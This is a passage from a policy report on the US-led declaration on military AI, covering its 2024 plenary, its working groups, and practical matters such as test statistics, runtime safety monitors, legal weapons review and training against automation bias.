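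Brazil's decision not to endorse the Declaration looks the easiest to explain, as it may have wanted formal rules rather than voluntary practice. In September 2025 it spoke in Geneva for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, based on the draft text by the expert group's chair. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

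The list of the 42 countries, which Palayer and Bruun give with a co-author in the yearbook's 2026 edition, makes that explanation doubtful. At least 19 of them had endorsed the Declaration, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden. Wanting negotiations in Geneva was plainly compatible with joining the US forum. (The joint statement also left open whether the instrument should be binding, which made it easier for such states to sign.)

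Brazil may have objected to the forum itself. It did not endorse the 2023 REAIM text either, but in 2025 it co-sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on both autonomous weapons and military AI. This record is consistent with a preference for discussing the subject at the UN, where every state has a seat. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI includes the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could fragment discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts. *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise observes that neither REAIM nor the Declaration is a universal process, but credits both with raising attention to the subject.

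India has no general objection to non-binding texts on AI. In November 2023, as the first states endorsed the Declaration, it supported the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of a British-hosted summit on AI safety. It has been warier about military AI, and declined to endorse the texts of the 2023 and 2024 REAIM summits. In Geneva, India questioned whether a proposed phrase on human control would apply at every stage from a weapon's design to its use. Israel raised the same doubt but still endorsed the Declaration, whose ten measures contain no general rule on human control. India may prefer not to make political promises about its own forces, particularly in a text that another power wrote.

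Saudi Arabia has revealed the least about its position. It abstained on the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, and on the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. It seems to habitually keep its options open, whoever the sponsor is. Closeness to Washington can hardly explain this, because Bahrain, Saudi Arabia's neighbour and close partner, endorsed the Declaration and took on a role in running the working groups.

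## The March 2024 plenary and its three working groups

The endorsing states held their first plenary on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland in College Park, just outside Washington. They held presentations and discussions behind closed doors, formed three working groups, and planned to meet again in 2025 to hear what the groups had done.

### Attendance and agenda

The State Department organised the plenary with the Pentagon, and CISSM, a research centre at the university, co-hosted it. CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024) gives the attendance as 161 representatives of 60 countries, some of them online. According to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 46 of the countries were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observer states, which published accounts do not name.

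A 54th state endorsed the Declaration during the plenary. About eight endorsing states missed this first meeting, and 14 governments that had not endorsed the Declaration sent observers.

The delegations included military officers as well as civilians from foreign ministries and science and technology agencies. A State Department official quoted in Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’* (2024) thought the invitation had been useful in itself, because each government had to work out which of its agencies dealt with military AI and whom to send. The official had an interest in saying so, but the point is plausible, since a ministry that has never written a policy on military AI may not have anyone responsible for it.

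The agenda nominally covered every military use of AI, from unmanned weapons to chatbots and personnel systems, but Breaking Defense reported that it drew heavily on the Pentagon's approach. Delegates heard about the Defense Department's 2020 ethics principles, and Pentagon staff took them through the department's Responsible AI Toolkit, online guidance released four months earlier. Mallory Stewart of the State Department gave the opening speech, and Madeline Mortelmans, the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, gave the second day's keynote.

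Other governments, including South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands, briefed the plenary on how they were turning the measures into policy. CISSM recorded unintended bias as a recurring theme, including the risk that it leads software to misidentify civilians. US Representative Ted Lieu raised the related problem that even developers cannot always explain how the most advanced models reach a result, which makes the result hard to trust.

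The plenary had two days for 60 countries to cover ten measures, so most delegations can have done little more than listen and ask a few questions. Any detailed comparison of practice would have to happen in smaller meetings.

### Nine measures for three groups

Before the plenary, US officials described a yearly cycle in which endorsing states would take turns hosting a plenary. Between plenaries, smaller sets of countries would hold exchanges, workshops and wargames, then report back. The next plenary would record the lessons and set the following year's agenda. The three working groups, which split nine of the declaration's ten measures among them, gave this loose plan a structure.

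| Group | Leaders | Measures | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Well-defined uses, rigorous testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care by staff, auditable records, training |
| Oversight | Austria, later with Germany | B, C, D | Legal review, supervision by senior officials, unintended bias |

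Each of the three groups covered a consecutive block of the Declaration's measures, in the order of the text. No single group was assigned Measure A, on adopting the principles and acting on them, presumably because all of the work served it.

The accountability group's subjects were mostly preventive, although "accountability" usually means that somebody answers for a wrongful act. The group was to look at whether staff understand a system's limits and whether the system's documentation explains how it works. Good records would help an investigator after a wrongful killing, but none of the ten measures deals with investigation or punishment.

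Bias also fits awkwardly in the oversight group. Senior officials can demand that developers reduce it, but engineers find it largely by testing, which belonged to the assurance group. If a program has learned to recognise tanks only from desert footage, a trial over farmland may expose the problem. The two groups would have needed to share information about bias.

Breaking Defense reported that the delegates picked the five countries to lead the groups. But the co-chairs presented their plans for the year during the same two days, which suggests that governments had settled much of the arrangement beforehand. The United States took the most technical subjects, where Mortelmans said "we felt we had particular comparative advantage". The other groups dealt more with people and institutions, where a country could contribute without a large AI industry.

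Austria had no co-chair at first. Germany had joined it by April 2025, when its government described itself as co-chair in a submission printed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Canada and Portugal were still partners seven months after the plenary, when Canada (2024) mentioned the partnership in a statement to a UN committee. The groups seem to have had no fixed membership, since the co-chairs invited any interested endorsing state to take part.

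Accounts differ on what the groups were supposed to produce. Austria told the UN that it and Germany had been "facilitating the sharing of best practices" on policy and common difficulties. Palayer and Bruun add a more ambitious task, developing technical standards. Ministries can choose whether to copy a shared practice, but a standard would specify, for example, what a test has to cover before a ministry can call it rigorous. The United States later described the forum only as a "government-to-government dialogue on practical steps" to implement the measures. It is unclear whether the governments ever agreed that the groups should write standards.

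### Why only governments took part

Stewart told Breaking Defense that the Declaration's forum was limited to governments and military uses so that participants could discuss "the challenges that they're experiencing, the questions that they have". Stewart contrasted this with the United Nations, which brings together every country on every issue, and REAIM, which includes activists and other non-governmental groups.

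Mortelmans put more weight on results, saying that the Declaration must be "not just a piece of paper" and that the work was about building states' ability to meet the standards they had accepted. This is a good argument for a practical forum of specialists but a weaker one for keeping it closed, since a university test engineer could help with the same work.

According to Just Security, the 2023 REAIM summit in The Hague also included a closed meeting of state representatives, held on the second day, alongside about 25 public panels run by different institutions. Closed meetings are normal in diplomacy, but the Declaration's forum was unusual in having no public sessions, so companies, academics and campaigners had no regular way to take part.

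A few outsiders did attend the plenary, although guest speakers hear only part of the discussion and have no say in what happens next. Paul Lopata, a research scientist at the university, told delegates about the campus's AI work and how hard it is to govern technologies with both civilian and military uses. Stewart said the State Department had thought it fitting to begin at a university doing technical work on AI instead of in a more traditional diplomatic setting. CISSM interpreted the choice partly as a symbol of partnership beyond government.

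Any UN member state can take part in a General Assembly debate without first endorsing a US text. The UN has also been more open to outside participants in discussions of military AI. Non-governmental organisations met alongside member states at its informal exchange on the subject in Geneva in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

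In the week of the plenary, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus. A senior US official told reporters that the United States had left military uses out of the resolution to get that consensus, and that there were "ample places" to discuss them, including elsewhere in the UN.

This raised the suspicion that Washington wanted to move the subject to a forum it controlled. The State Department official who previewed the plenary denied any attempt to bypass or undermine the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and argued that disagreement there should not stop governments from making progress on other issues and in other places. The denial is reasonable, since the Geneva group's mandate excludes most of the College Park agenda, but the choice of forum also suited the United States.

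### Scrutiny and US influence

The main drawback of a closed forum is that nobody outside it can check what governments tell one another. If a defence ministry tells a working group that it tests its targeting software rigorously, the other ministries, many of them allies, have little reason to embarrass it by asking for the error rate, and may not want to be asked for their own. An independent engineer would be more likely to ask. The Declaration already allows a government to limit the auditing of its systems to its own defence staff, so a closed exchange removes another opportunity for outside scrutiny.

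Canada and Germany, which each co-chaired a working group, evidently thought that talks among governments were not enough. In comments to the UN in 2025, Canada noted that much of the expertise on AI is in companies and universities, and argued for involving them along with civil society and humanitarian organisations. Germany wanted discussions to take account of industry, civil society and academia. Neither government was criticising the Declaration's forum, and Germany praised it in the same submission.

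The United Nations report also records a concern that the results of initiatives like this one did not reflect every state's views. A practice that 50 governments have adopted can become a norm for states that had no part in choosing it.

Another worry was that "best practice" would come to mean US practice. The United States wrote the first text, convened the plenary, supplied much of its content and co-led the technical group. Mortelmans denied any wish to impose US standards on countries with different strategic cultures, institutions and levels of technology, and Stewart said "we don't have a monopoly on good ideas". Both may well have been sincere, but US practice could spread without any pressure. A ministry with three people working on AI and no test manual of its own will probably borrow the one it is offered, and in College Park that was usually the Pentagon's.

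A small ministry would save effort by borrowing a procedure, but one written for the Pentagon may require test ranges, specialist lawyers and layers of senior officials that the ministry does not have.

The best defence of the closed format is that officials will discuss weaknesses only in private, but this applies better to a small meeting of trusted partners than to the plenary. There is a strong case for keeping technical failures confidential, because if an officer says publicly that a drone's software fails to recognise vehicles in snow, an enemy learns when to move its vehicles. But few officers would describe a serious flaw in a current weapon to 60 governments, 14 of which had not endorsed the Declaration, with some delegates listening online.

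In a meeting of that size, privacy could protect officials mostly from embarrassment. An official might admit that the ministry had no policy, or had bought a system without knowing how to test it. For many of the endorsing states, this was probably the more useful kind of honesty. As a compromise, a group could hold its discussions in private and then publish a checklist without revealing whose mistake had prompted each item.

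On US dominance, the organisers could reply that the Pentagon had things to learn. Mortelmans singled out Ukraine, an endorsing state, for its "unique experience" of AI and autonomy in war. Ukraine told the UN in 2025 that it was developing and using military AI. The dangers it listed included weapons rushed into service with poor target identification, and cyber interference that stops a system from working as intended. Ukraine was facing in combat the kinds of testing and safeguard problems that the Pentagon had addressed in policy for a decade.

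None of the three countries that CISSM names as giving briefings, including Ukraine, went on to lead a working group, although US officials praised their experience. Ukraine was at war and had an obvious reason to leave the administrative work to others.

Austria's role is better evidence against the charge that the United States merely exported its own practice. Austria led the group responsible for legal review, even though it disagreed with the United States over a treaty and human control. A government that wanted only to spread its own doctrine would be unlikely to have welcomed that choice. US influence was probably strongest in the assurance group, which a US official chaired and where the Pentagon had the most detailed procedures to offer.

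## The assurance group: defined uses, testing and safeguards

The United States and Bahrain led the group responsible for measures H, I and J, but there seems to be no public agenda, membership list or finding from it. The description of a UN side event on the Declaration in October 2024 mentioned "expert-level exchanges" and capacity-building, but not the group. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what Bahrain contributed or how much the group did after the plenary.

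The material the Pentagon brought to the plenary, including its Responsible AI Toolkit, is public. According to Breaking Defense, Mallory Stewart called the talk by Matthew Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, "amazing", and Johnson said days later that the feedback had been "incredibly positive", though neither was a neutral judge.

A month before the plenary, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) presented the toolkit as a common framework that allies could use to develop "shared assurance cases". If two ministries set out their assurance arguments and evidence in the same way, each can follow the other's reasoning. The Pentagon had already made a version of the toolkit for NATO and was working on it with South Korea. Judging from US plans, the assurance group was probably meant to continue in this direction.

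### The measures as engineering tasks

Under measure H, a ministry states what a system is for. Stewart told Breaking Defense that this "sounds very basic" but is easy to get wrong, and mentioned the lawyers who were fined for ChatGPT briefs that cited invented cases.

A usable definition for the program that marks armoured vehicles in drone video might read: "marks tanks in daylight colour video, filmed from 500 to 1,500 metres over farmland, for an analyst who checks every mark." It should also list exclusions, such as night, snow, thermal cameras and any use in which a mark leads directly to a strike. Without these limits, testers don't know what to film and commanders don't know when to stop relying on the program.

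Measure I requires testing within those limits for as long as the system is in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which lists the Declaration among its key policy documents, explains why machine learning makes this difficult. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within a known range of safe heights and speeds, so engineers can test some points and estimate what happens between them. A machine-learning model may fail abruptly after a tiny change in its input, anywhere within the conditions its developers built it for. Standard ways of choosing test points therefore tend to make the model look more predictable than it is. The guidebook advises testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often by different methods.

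Measure J covers safeguards against failure. One is an off switch, but somebody has to notice the failure before using it. The guidebook describes a design called runtime assurance, in which developers pair the machine-learning model with a simpler, more dependable alternative. A monitor checks in real time whether the input resembles the training data, whether the output looks abnormal, and whether a slight change in the input would alter the result. If a check fails, the system switches to the alternative. For the drone program, the alternative could be an analyst who searches the video unaided.

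Testers of this design must also show that the monitor catches the bad cases, that the switch happens in time and that the alternative works. If the alternative is an analyst taking over after six hours with nothing to do, that person may perform poorly.

Britain's military aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (2025), also favours containing failures. It warned that AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify, and said it could not yet prescribe solutions "without architectural mitigation". This means engineers may have to design the rest of the aircraft to limit the harm from an AI failure.

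### The toolkit, stage by stage

The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is a website that takes a project team through questions about its system and links to more than 70 tools for answering them. Labels on each question show who does the work, who gives final approval, and whom the team should consult or inform. The team should settle some questions, called "gates", before moving to the next stage. The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal authority, although the developers of an autonomous weapon can use it to show that they have followed the Pentagon's ethics principles.

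The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* divides a project into seven stages, which the table paraphrases.

| Stage | Main work | Main record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake | Look up earlier lessons and relevant law, consult the people concerned, describe the use | Decision on whether to proceed |
| Ideation | Turn the need into specifications, identify risks, assign responsibilities | Statements of concern |
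| Assessment | Define success and failure, examine the data, ask whether AI suits the task | Data card |
| Development or acquisition | Build or buy the system, with instruments that help testers observe it | Updated documents |
| Testing | Test the parts and the whole system | Updated risk assessments, data cards and model cards |
| Integration and deployment | Test on the real hardware, train users, set up incident reporting | Incident log and summaries for senior officials |
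| Use | Monitor, retrain and eventually retire the system | Lessons learned and near misses |

A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it lacks. A model card gives a trained model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses.

For the tank-marking program, the process would start with a commander who needs to find armour in hours of video. At the ideation stage, the Department of Defense has the team turn that need into functions and then into technical specifications. The team also writes statements of concern, each a sentence or two long, with an estimated likelihood and impact. One might be "The program may mark tractors as tanks." The team proposes a remedy for each concern and tracks it throughout the system's life.

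At the assessment stage, the Department of Defense asks which type of error the team most needs to avoid. A program that marks every large vehicle will not miss any tanks, but the analyst will soon ignore it. In a similar example from the 2025 guidebook, a contractor earns more if its chemical-agent detector catches a higher share of attacks. The detector may then raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. The department also asks whether the data represent the place where the system will be used, and whether a tool without AI could do the job.

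Testing begins with the separate parts and moves to the whole system. The Department of Defense wants the team to try natural disturbances, deliberate attacks, human error and misuse. Before deployment, it asks for a further test on the hardware that troops will use, and for a procedure to find the root cause of later failures. Once the system is in service, the department expects the team to watch for drift, meaning changes in the data or surroundings since training, and to be able to switch the system off or restore an earlier version. Near misses go into a repository so that the department's other projects can learn from them.

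This is a sensible set of questions, and a small ministry could adopt much of it without a test range. Its weakness is that each project sets most of its own thresholds at the gates. The process is thorough when the team is careful, but a hurried team can pass every gate by setting low thresholds.

The 2024 slides used the name "GATE" for a toolkit filter that displayed only the most essential questions. In slides posted in September 2025, Johnson (2025) called what appears to be the same feature the "Rapid Deployment Toolkit".

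### Who tests, and with which data

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect nine months after the plenary, has the authority that the toolkit lacks. It governs operational testing, in which people who did not build a system test it under realistic conditions.

Developers train the model on one dataset and tune it on another. They share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the trained model in the same way. The testers must keep a fourth secret, because developers who have seen it can train a model to pass the test, even without meaning to. This fourth set must share no examples with the others and should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs.

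The manual also divides the work. The program manager gives testers access to the training data and the model's specifications, and decides in advance which changes after fielding will require new tests. The test agency plans and runs the trials and records unexpected behaviour. Teams that test how well a system survives attack must also try to poison its data and deceive it. For major programs, only the Pentagon's director of operational testing can approve exceptions.

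Other endorsing states were writing guidance too. The UK Ministry of Defence issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, companion guidance for British suppliers treats assurance as a recurring cycle and calls for evidence about the whole system as well as the model's scores. The wider evidence matters because technical measures may not match performance in operations, according to the think tank CNAS (2025).

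Britain has also found such guidance hard to apply. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical challenges of putting the directive into effect. A comparison of British and American difficulties would have suited the assurance group well, but there is no public record of whether it made one.

### What 300 clean trials prove

In an example invented for this report, testers show the tank-marking program 300 civilian vehicles, each filmed on a separate occasion within the program's stated limits. The program makes no critical errors, meaning it never marks a civilian vehicle as a tank.

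This does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

After 300 trials without an error, the upper bound on a program's error rate is about 1%. A program with a higher error rate would get through all 300 without an error less than one time in twenty. After 3,000 error-free trials, the bound falls to about 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, so strong claims about rare errors require a lot of testing.

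Whether 1% is good enough depends on the use. If the program looks at 5,000 civilian vehicles in a month, a 1% rate means 50 false marks. An analyst who checks every mark could deal with them. If a munition acted on the marks without a check, even a 0.1% rate, or five false marks, could be a disaster.

A single error would raise the bound for 300 trials to about 1.6%. A developer might dismiss it as the result of a bad camera angle, so the testers should agree on what counts as an error before they start.

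The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred frames of the same tractor crossing a field are closer to one trial than to 300. The result covers only false marks, and testers would need trials with real tanks to put a bound on how often the system misses them.

### When the bound lapses

The bound applies to one version of the program in the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose 270 of the 300 vehicles were on farmland and 30 were in snow. The bound for snow alone, based on 30 trials, is about 10%. If the unit then moves to a desert, where the testers ran no trials, the test gives no bound, although the program may still work well there.

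A new camera causes the same problem, because the program receives images with different colours, sharpness or noise. Engineers may also compress a model to fit a drone's small processor, and under the manual, testers should consider whether compression changes the model's performance.

Deception is worse, because an enemy picks the conditions deliberately. Three thousand randomly chosen trials might include no tank under a particular kind of netting, and an enemy who discovers that the netting works will put it on every tank. Running more random trials is an inefficient way to find such weaknesses. The 2025 guidebook recommends searching for failures, using each result to help choose the next input. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme to do this in the field. According to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked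 Questions* (2025), teams were to attack battlefield AI on test ranges in events lasting at least seven days. Such a search produces a list of weaknesses but no error rate, because the attackers are looking for the worst cases.

Strictly speaking, an updated model is untested. Testers would rerun the old trials to see whether anything has got worse, and add new vehicles that the developers have never seen. The new vehicles matter most if the developers used earlier failures to retrain the model, because the old trials are then part of its training data. Testers should also repeat the trials on the real hardware and recheck the safeguards, since a monitor designed around the old model may fail to detect the new one's errors.

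It is harder to say how much of the old evidence still counts after an update. Repeating every test after each minor correction would make updates very slow, but with machine learning it is unsafe to assume that a small correction has small effects. The guidebook recommends combining trials with other evidence, including mathematical proofs of limits on a model's errors where possible, but it gives no general rule for how much retesting is enough. It also warns that test teams that would once have disbanded after a system was fielded will have to stay in place.

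The Pentagon's directive on autonomy requires a new senior review for a variant of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval.

### What one ministry could tell another

The ministry in this example could share its test design and thresholds without revealing the program's weaknesses. It could explain what it counted as a trial, how it kept the trials independent and who held the withheld data. Its thresholds might be 300 clean trials for a tool that only alerts an analyst and 3,000 before the program helps to select targets.

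Sharing categories of failure would also be useful. A ministry could give others a valuable warning, such as "the program failed after we replaced the camera" or "the monitor worked, but operators ignored it," without naming the drone. Another ministry that had planned to test only the model would learn to test the camera and the operators as well.

The ministry would probably withhold the footage, the model, the error rates for each type of terrain and details of any camouflage that defeated the program. It might also withhold some thresholds, because they reveal how much risk it accepts.

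*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop where participants from AI companies, academia and government proposed that states share evaluations, datasets and incident reports. They recognised that states are reluctant to reveal their capabilities, but argued that safety research is separate enough from performance research for governments to cooperate on the first and restrict the second. This separation works better for test methods than for test results, which can expose a weapon's weaknesses.

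Close allies can go further. In a trial under AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, American and British autonomous vehicles carried out missions while Australia interfered with them, according to Defense Advancement's *AI & Autonomy Collaboration Advanced by AUKUS Trial*. One aim was to make the vehicles better at withstanding electronic warfare, lasers and attacks on satellite navigation. Each country presumably learned a lot about the others' weaknesses, so the three seem very unlikely to let 55 more governments observe such a trial.

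For the many endorsing states that buy their systems, the most useful result of the exchange may be a list of questions for suppliers. They could ask how many independent trials the supplier ran, in what conditions and on which version, and who chose the data. A ministry can ask these questions without having a test range, and a supplier that claims "99% accuracy" should be able to answer them.

### Language models and the 2023 measures

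The tank-marking program does one task, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can summarise reports, write code or propose a plan, and users may give it tasks that its developers never considered. In the 2025 guidebook, Pentagon officials describe the testing of such generative AI as "still in its infancy" and note that testers may have to establish which tasks a model can do reliably besides the one they set out to test. Generative AI systems were spreading fastest, but the December 2024 manual, which contains the Pentagon's most detailed binding procedures, excludes them until test procedures mature.

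The Department of Defense has published a generative AI version of the toolkit, with 33 additional tools and a guide to help teams decide whether they need generative AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making regular standardised tests a formal part of Pentagon testing.

In January 2026, the US Army awarded a contract worth up to about $6.3 million for software to detect unpredictable AI behaviour, according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's 'unpredictable behaviors' and safeguard autonomous systems* (2026). The software is meant to map a system's inputs, actions and events so that analysts can look for unexpected behaviour before, during and after field tests. At the time, the Pentagon AI office's web page on assurance contained only the words "coming soon".

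The Pentagon wants to deploy AI faster. A strategy memo from January 2026 makes the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release a main criterion for buying AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo also treats test and evaluation as a possible source of "blockers" to remove. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "we are blowing up these barriers", as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The Pentagon had already cut its testing staff. A slow approval process can leave troops with an obsolete model, but a team that wanted people to grade 3,000 trials of each new release within 30 days would have to grade 100 a day.

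Measure H still makes sense for language models if a ministry defines the task rather than the model itself. "Summarises intercepted messages for an analyst who can see the originals" is a well-defined use. Giving all staff a blank text box does not define a use precisely enough to help a tester.

Measure I is harder to meet. The 3/n calculation requires a clear definition of an error and a fair sample of future tasks. Two competent analysts may disagree about whether a summary left out something critical, and nobody can sample in advance everything users will type. Automated tests can cover more cases quickly, but a model may do well on them because similar questions were in its training data.

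Under measure J, switching off a chatbot is easy, but noticing its failures is hard because a false summary can read as fluently as a true one. The dependable way to check a summary is to read the original messages, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

Measure I's safety check for "self-learning or continuously updating" systems addresses one part of the problem. A language model that its supplier replaces every few months arguably fits that description, even if it learns nothing while in service. For example, a ministry that has set up its model to refuse requests to pick targets should check that each replacement also refuses them.

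## The accountability and oversight groups: training, records, legal review and senior approval

The other two working groups covered measures B to G, which mostly concern a system's operators and auditors, the lawyers who review it and the officials who approve it. Canada and Portugal led the accountability group. Austria led the oversight group, later with Germany. Both groups met in private, but some of the national practice they could have compared is public, and much of that is American, as it is for testing.

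### Care and records

Under measure E, staff should take appropriate care when they build, field or use AI. The care required depends on the job. With the program that marks tanks in drone video, a developer takes care by checking that people labelled the training footage correctly, a commander by not using the program in snow if testers never tried it there, and an analyst by looking at each vehicle before accepting the mark. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons applies the same standard to anyone who authorises, directs or operates them. Nobody can check "appropriate care" until a ministry defines it in specific terms, such as a minimum time for each mark or a maximum number of marks per shift.

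Measure F concerns records. Suppose a program marks a tractor as a tank, an analyst accepts the mark and an aircraft bombs the tractor. Investigators would want to know which version of the program was running, what image it received, how long the analyst looked at the result and what instructors had taught the analyst about the program's limits. Records kept under Measure F may not include all of this, because the measure mainly covers how engineers built a system and does not expressly cover logs of what the system did in a particular operation.

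In June 2026, a US Senate committee proposed going further, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Its draft defence bill would require the systems it covers to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The "logic" is the difficult part because engineers can log all of a neural network's inputs and outputs, but the calculations in between do not form a reason that a person could read. Several governments raised this "black box" problem in views the United Nations collected in 2025. The Pentagon's directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can explain and audit, whereas measure F requires only that they can understand and audit it.

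An auditor can still learn a lot without a full explanation. They can run the same image through the same version again, then change the light or remove the tractor's trailer to find out what triggers the mistake. This works only if the ministry has kept the image and the old version. A ministry that bought the program would also need a contract giving it access to both.

### Training people not to over-trust machines

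Measure G applies to both the general who approves a system and the analyst who uses it. Their training should counter automation bias, because a human check is useful only if the person sometimes overrules the machine.

There has been little experimental evidence on how soldiers behave in this position. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

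In most rounds, the cadet gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had been to university.

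The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets were also much more willing to change their answer if the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public made almost no distinction. Good training should lead people to trust a system more when there is better evidence for it, as the cadets did.

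Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show that training caused the difference. Cadets averaged 77% in the practice rounds, while the public averaged 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove this effect. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Testing the same cadets before and after a course would better show whether measure G works.

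The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials, and concludes that both groups distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Both rates are probably far too high. The researchers counted participants as following advice only if they switched answers, and the 516 cadet trials are close to the total for all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524, since four of the nine test conditions involved an AI). The "rejections" therefore seem to include many cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The over-trust result does not have this problem, because it counts only participants who switched to a wrong answer.

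Too little trust in a system can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the information. Measure G mentions only automation bias, so a ministry that followed it too narrowly might train its analysts to ignore a good system.

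At a 1% error rate, the tank program would produce 50 false marks a month. Analysts would accept about four of them if they accepted wrong marks at the cadets' rate, and about nine at the public's rate. The real numbers could be higher, because the cadets gave their own answer before they received any advice, while the analyst sees the program's mark first.

More accurate software does not remove the need for training. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 correct marks in a row may barely look at the next one. Trainers could plant known errors in exercises and count how many the analysts catch, much as airport security tests its staff with images of fake weapons. The accountability group could have compared such methods without revealing how any particular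 weapon performs.

### Legal reviews under Article 36

Measure B gives legal review as an example of how a state can ensure that its forces use AI lawfully. Most endorsing states must already review weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a party to the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

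The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind it. It reviews weapons under its own policy instead. The directive requires a legal review when the Pentagon intends to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Israel and Türkiye, which endorsed the Declaration, are not parties to the protocol either. For these states, measure B adds a political commitment where there is no treaty duty.

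Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure. National practice varies, but a thorough review usually works through questions like these:

1. Is the item a weapon, means or method of warfare, and is it new? A major change to an old weapon can make it new.
2. Does a specific rule ban it, as with chemical weapons or blinding lasers?
3. Would it cause unnecessary suffering by its nature?
4. Can its users direct it at a military target and limit its effects as the law requires?
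5. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?
6. Should approval come with conditions, such as use only in daylight or away from towns?

AI makes several of these questions harder. If a munition homes in on whatever the tank program marks, the program's error rate is part of the legal evidence. But that rate changes with the terrain, the light and the enemy's camouflage, and the law sets no acceptable level. Lawyers therefore need test engineers to explain the test results, and would probably have to limit their approval to the conditions tested.

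Reviewers also have to consider proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. No reviewer can make that judgment years before an attack, and the tank program can't make it at all, but the reviewer can ask whether a commander will know enough to make it at launch. A commander might know which civilians are near a munition that searches one field for two minutes, but could hardly know this for one that searches a district for ten hours.

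Retraining also complicates legal review, because the weapon in service may come to behave quite differently from the one the lawyers approved. But lawyers will not be able to keep up if every new version of the model counts as a new weapon. A ministry could decide in advance which changes require another review, for example a new type of target or a new region.

The version of the program that only advises an analyst may not get a legal review, because it is not a weapon. Some lawyers would call it a means or method of warfare, since it affects whom a force attacks, but others would not. If an aircraft drops an ordinary bomb on the tractor, the bomb may have passed its legal review decades ago. Measure B applies to military AI in general, so the oversight group has a reason to discuss this gap even if its members disagree about how far Article 36 reaches.

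States that buy weapons have the same duty as those that build them, but they often have fewer lawyers and none of the supplier's test data. Buyers would benefit from knowing what evidence another government's lawyers required before approving a similar system.

### Senior approval in the United States

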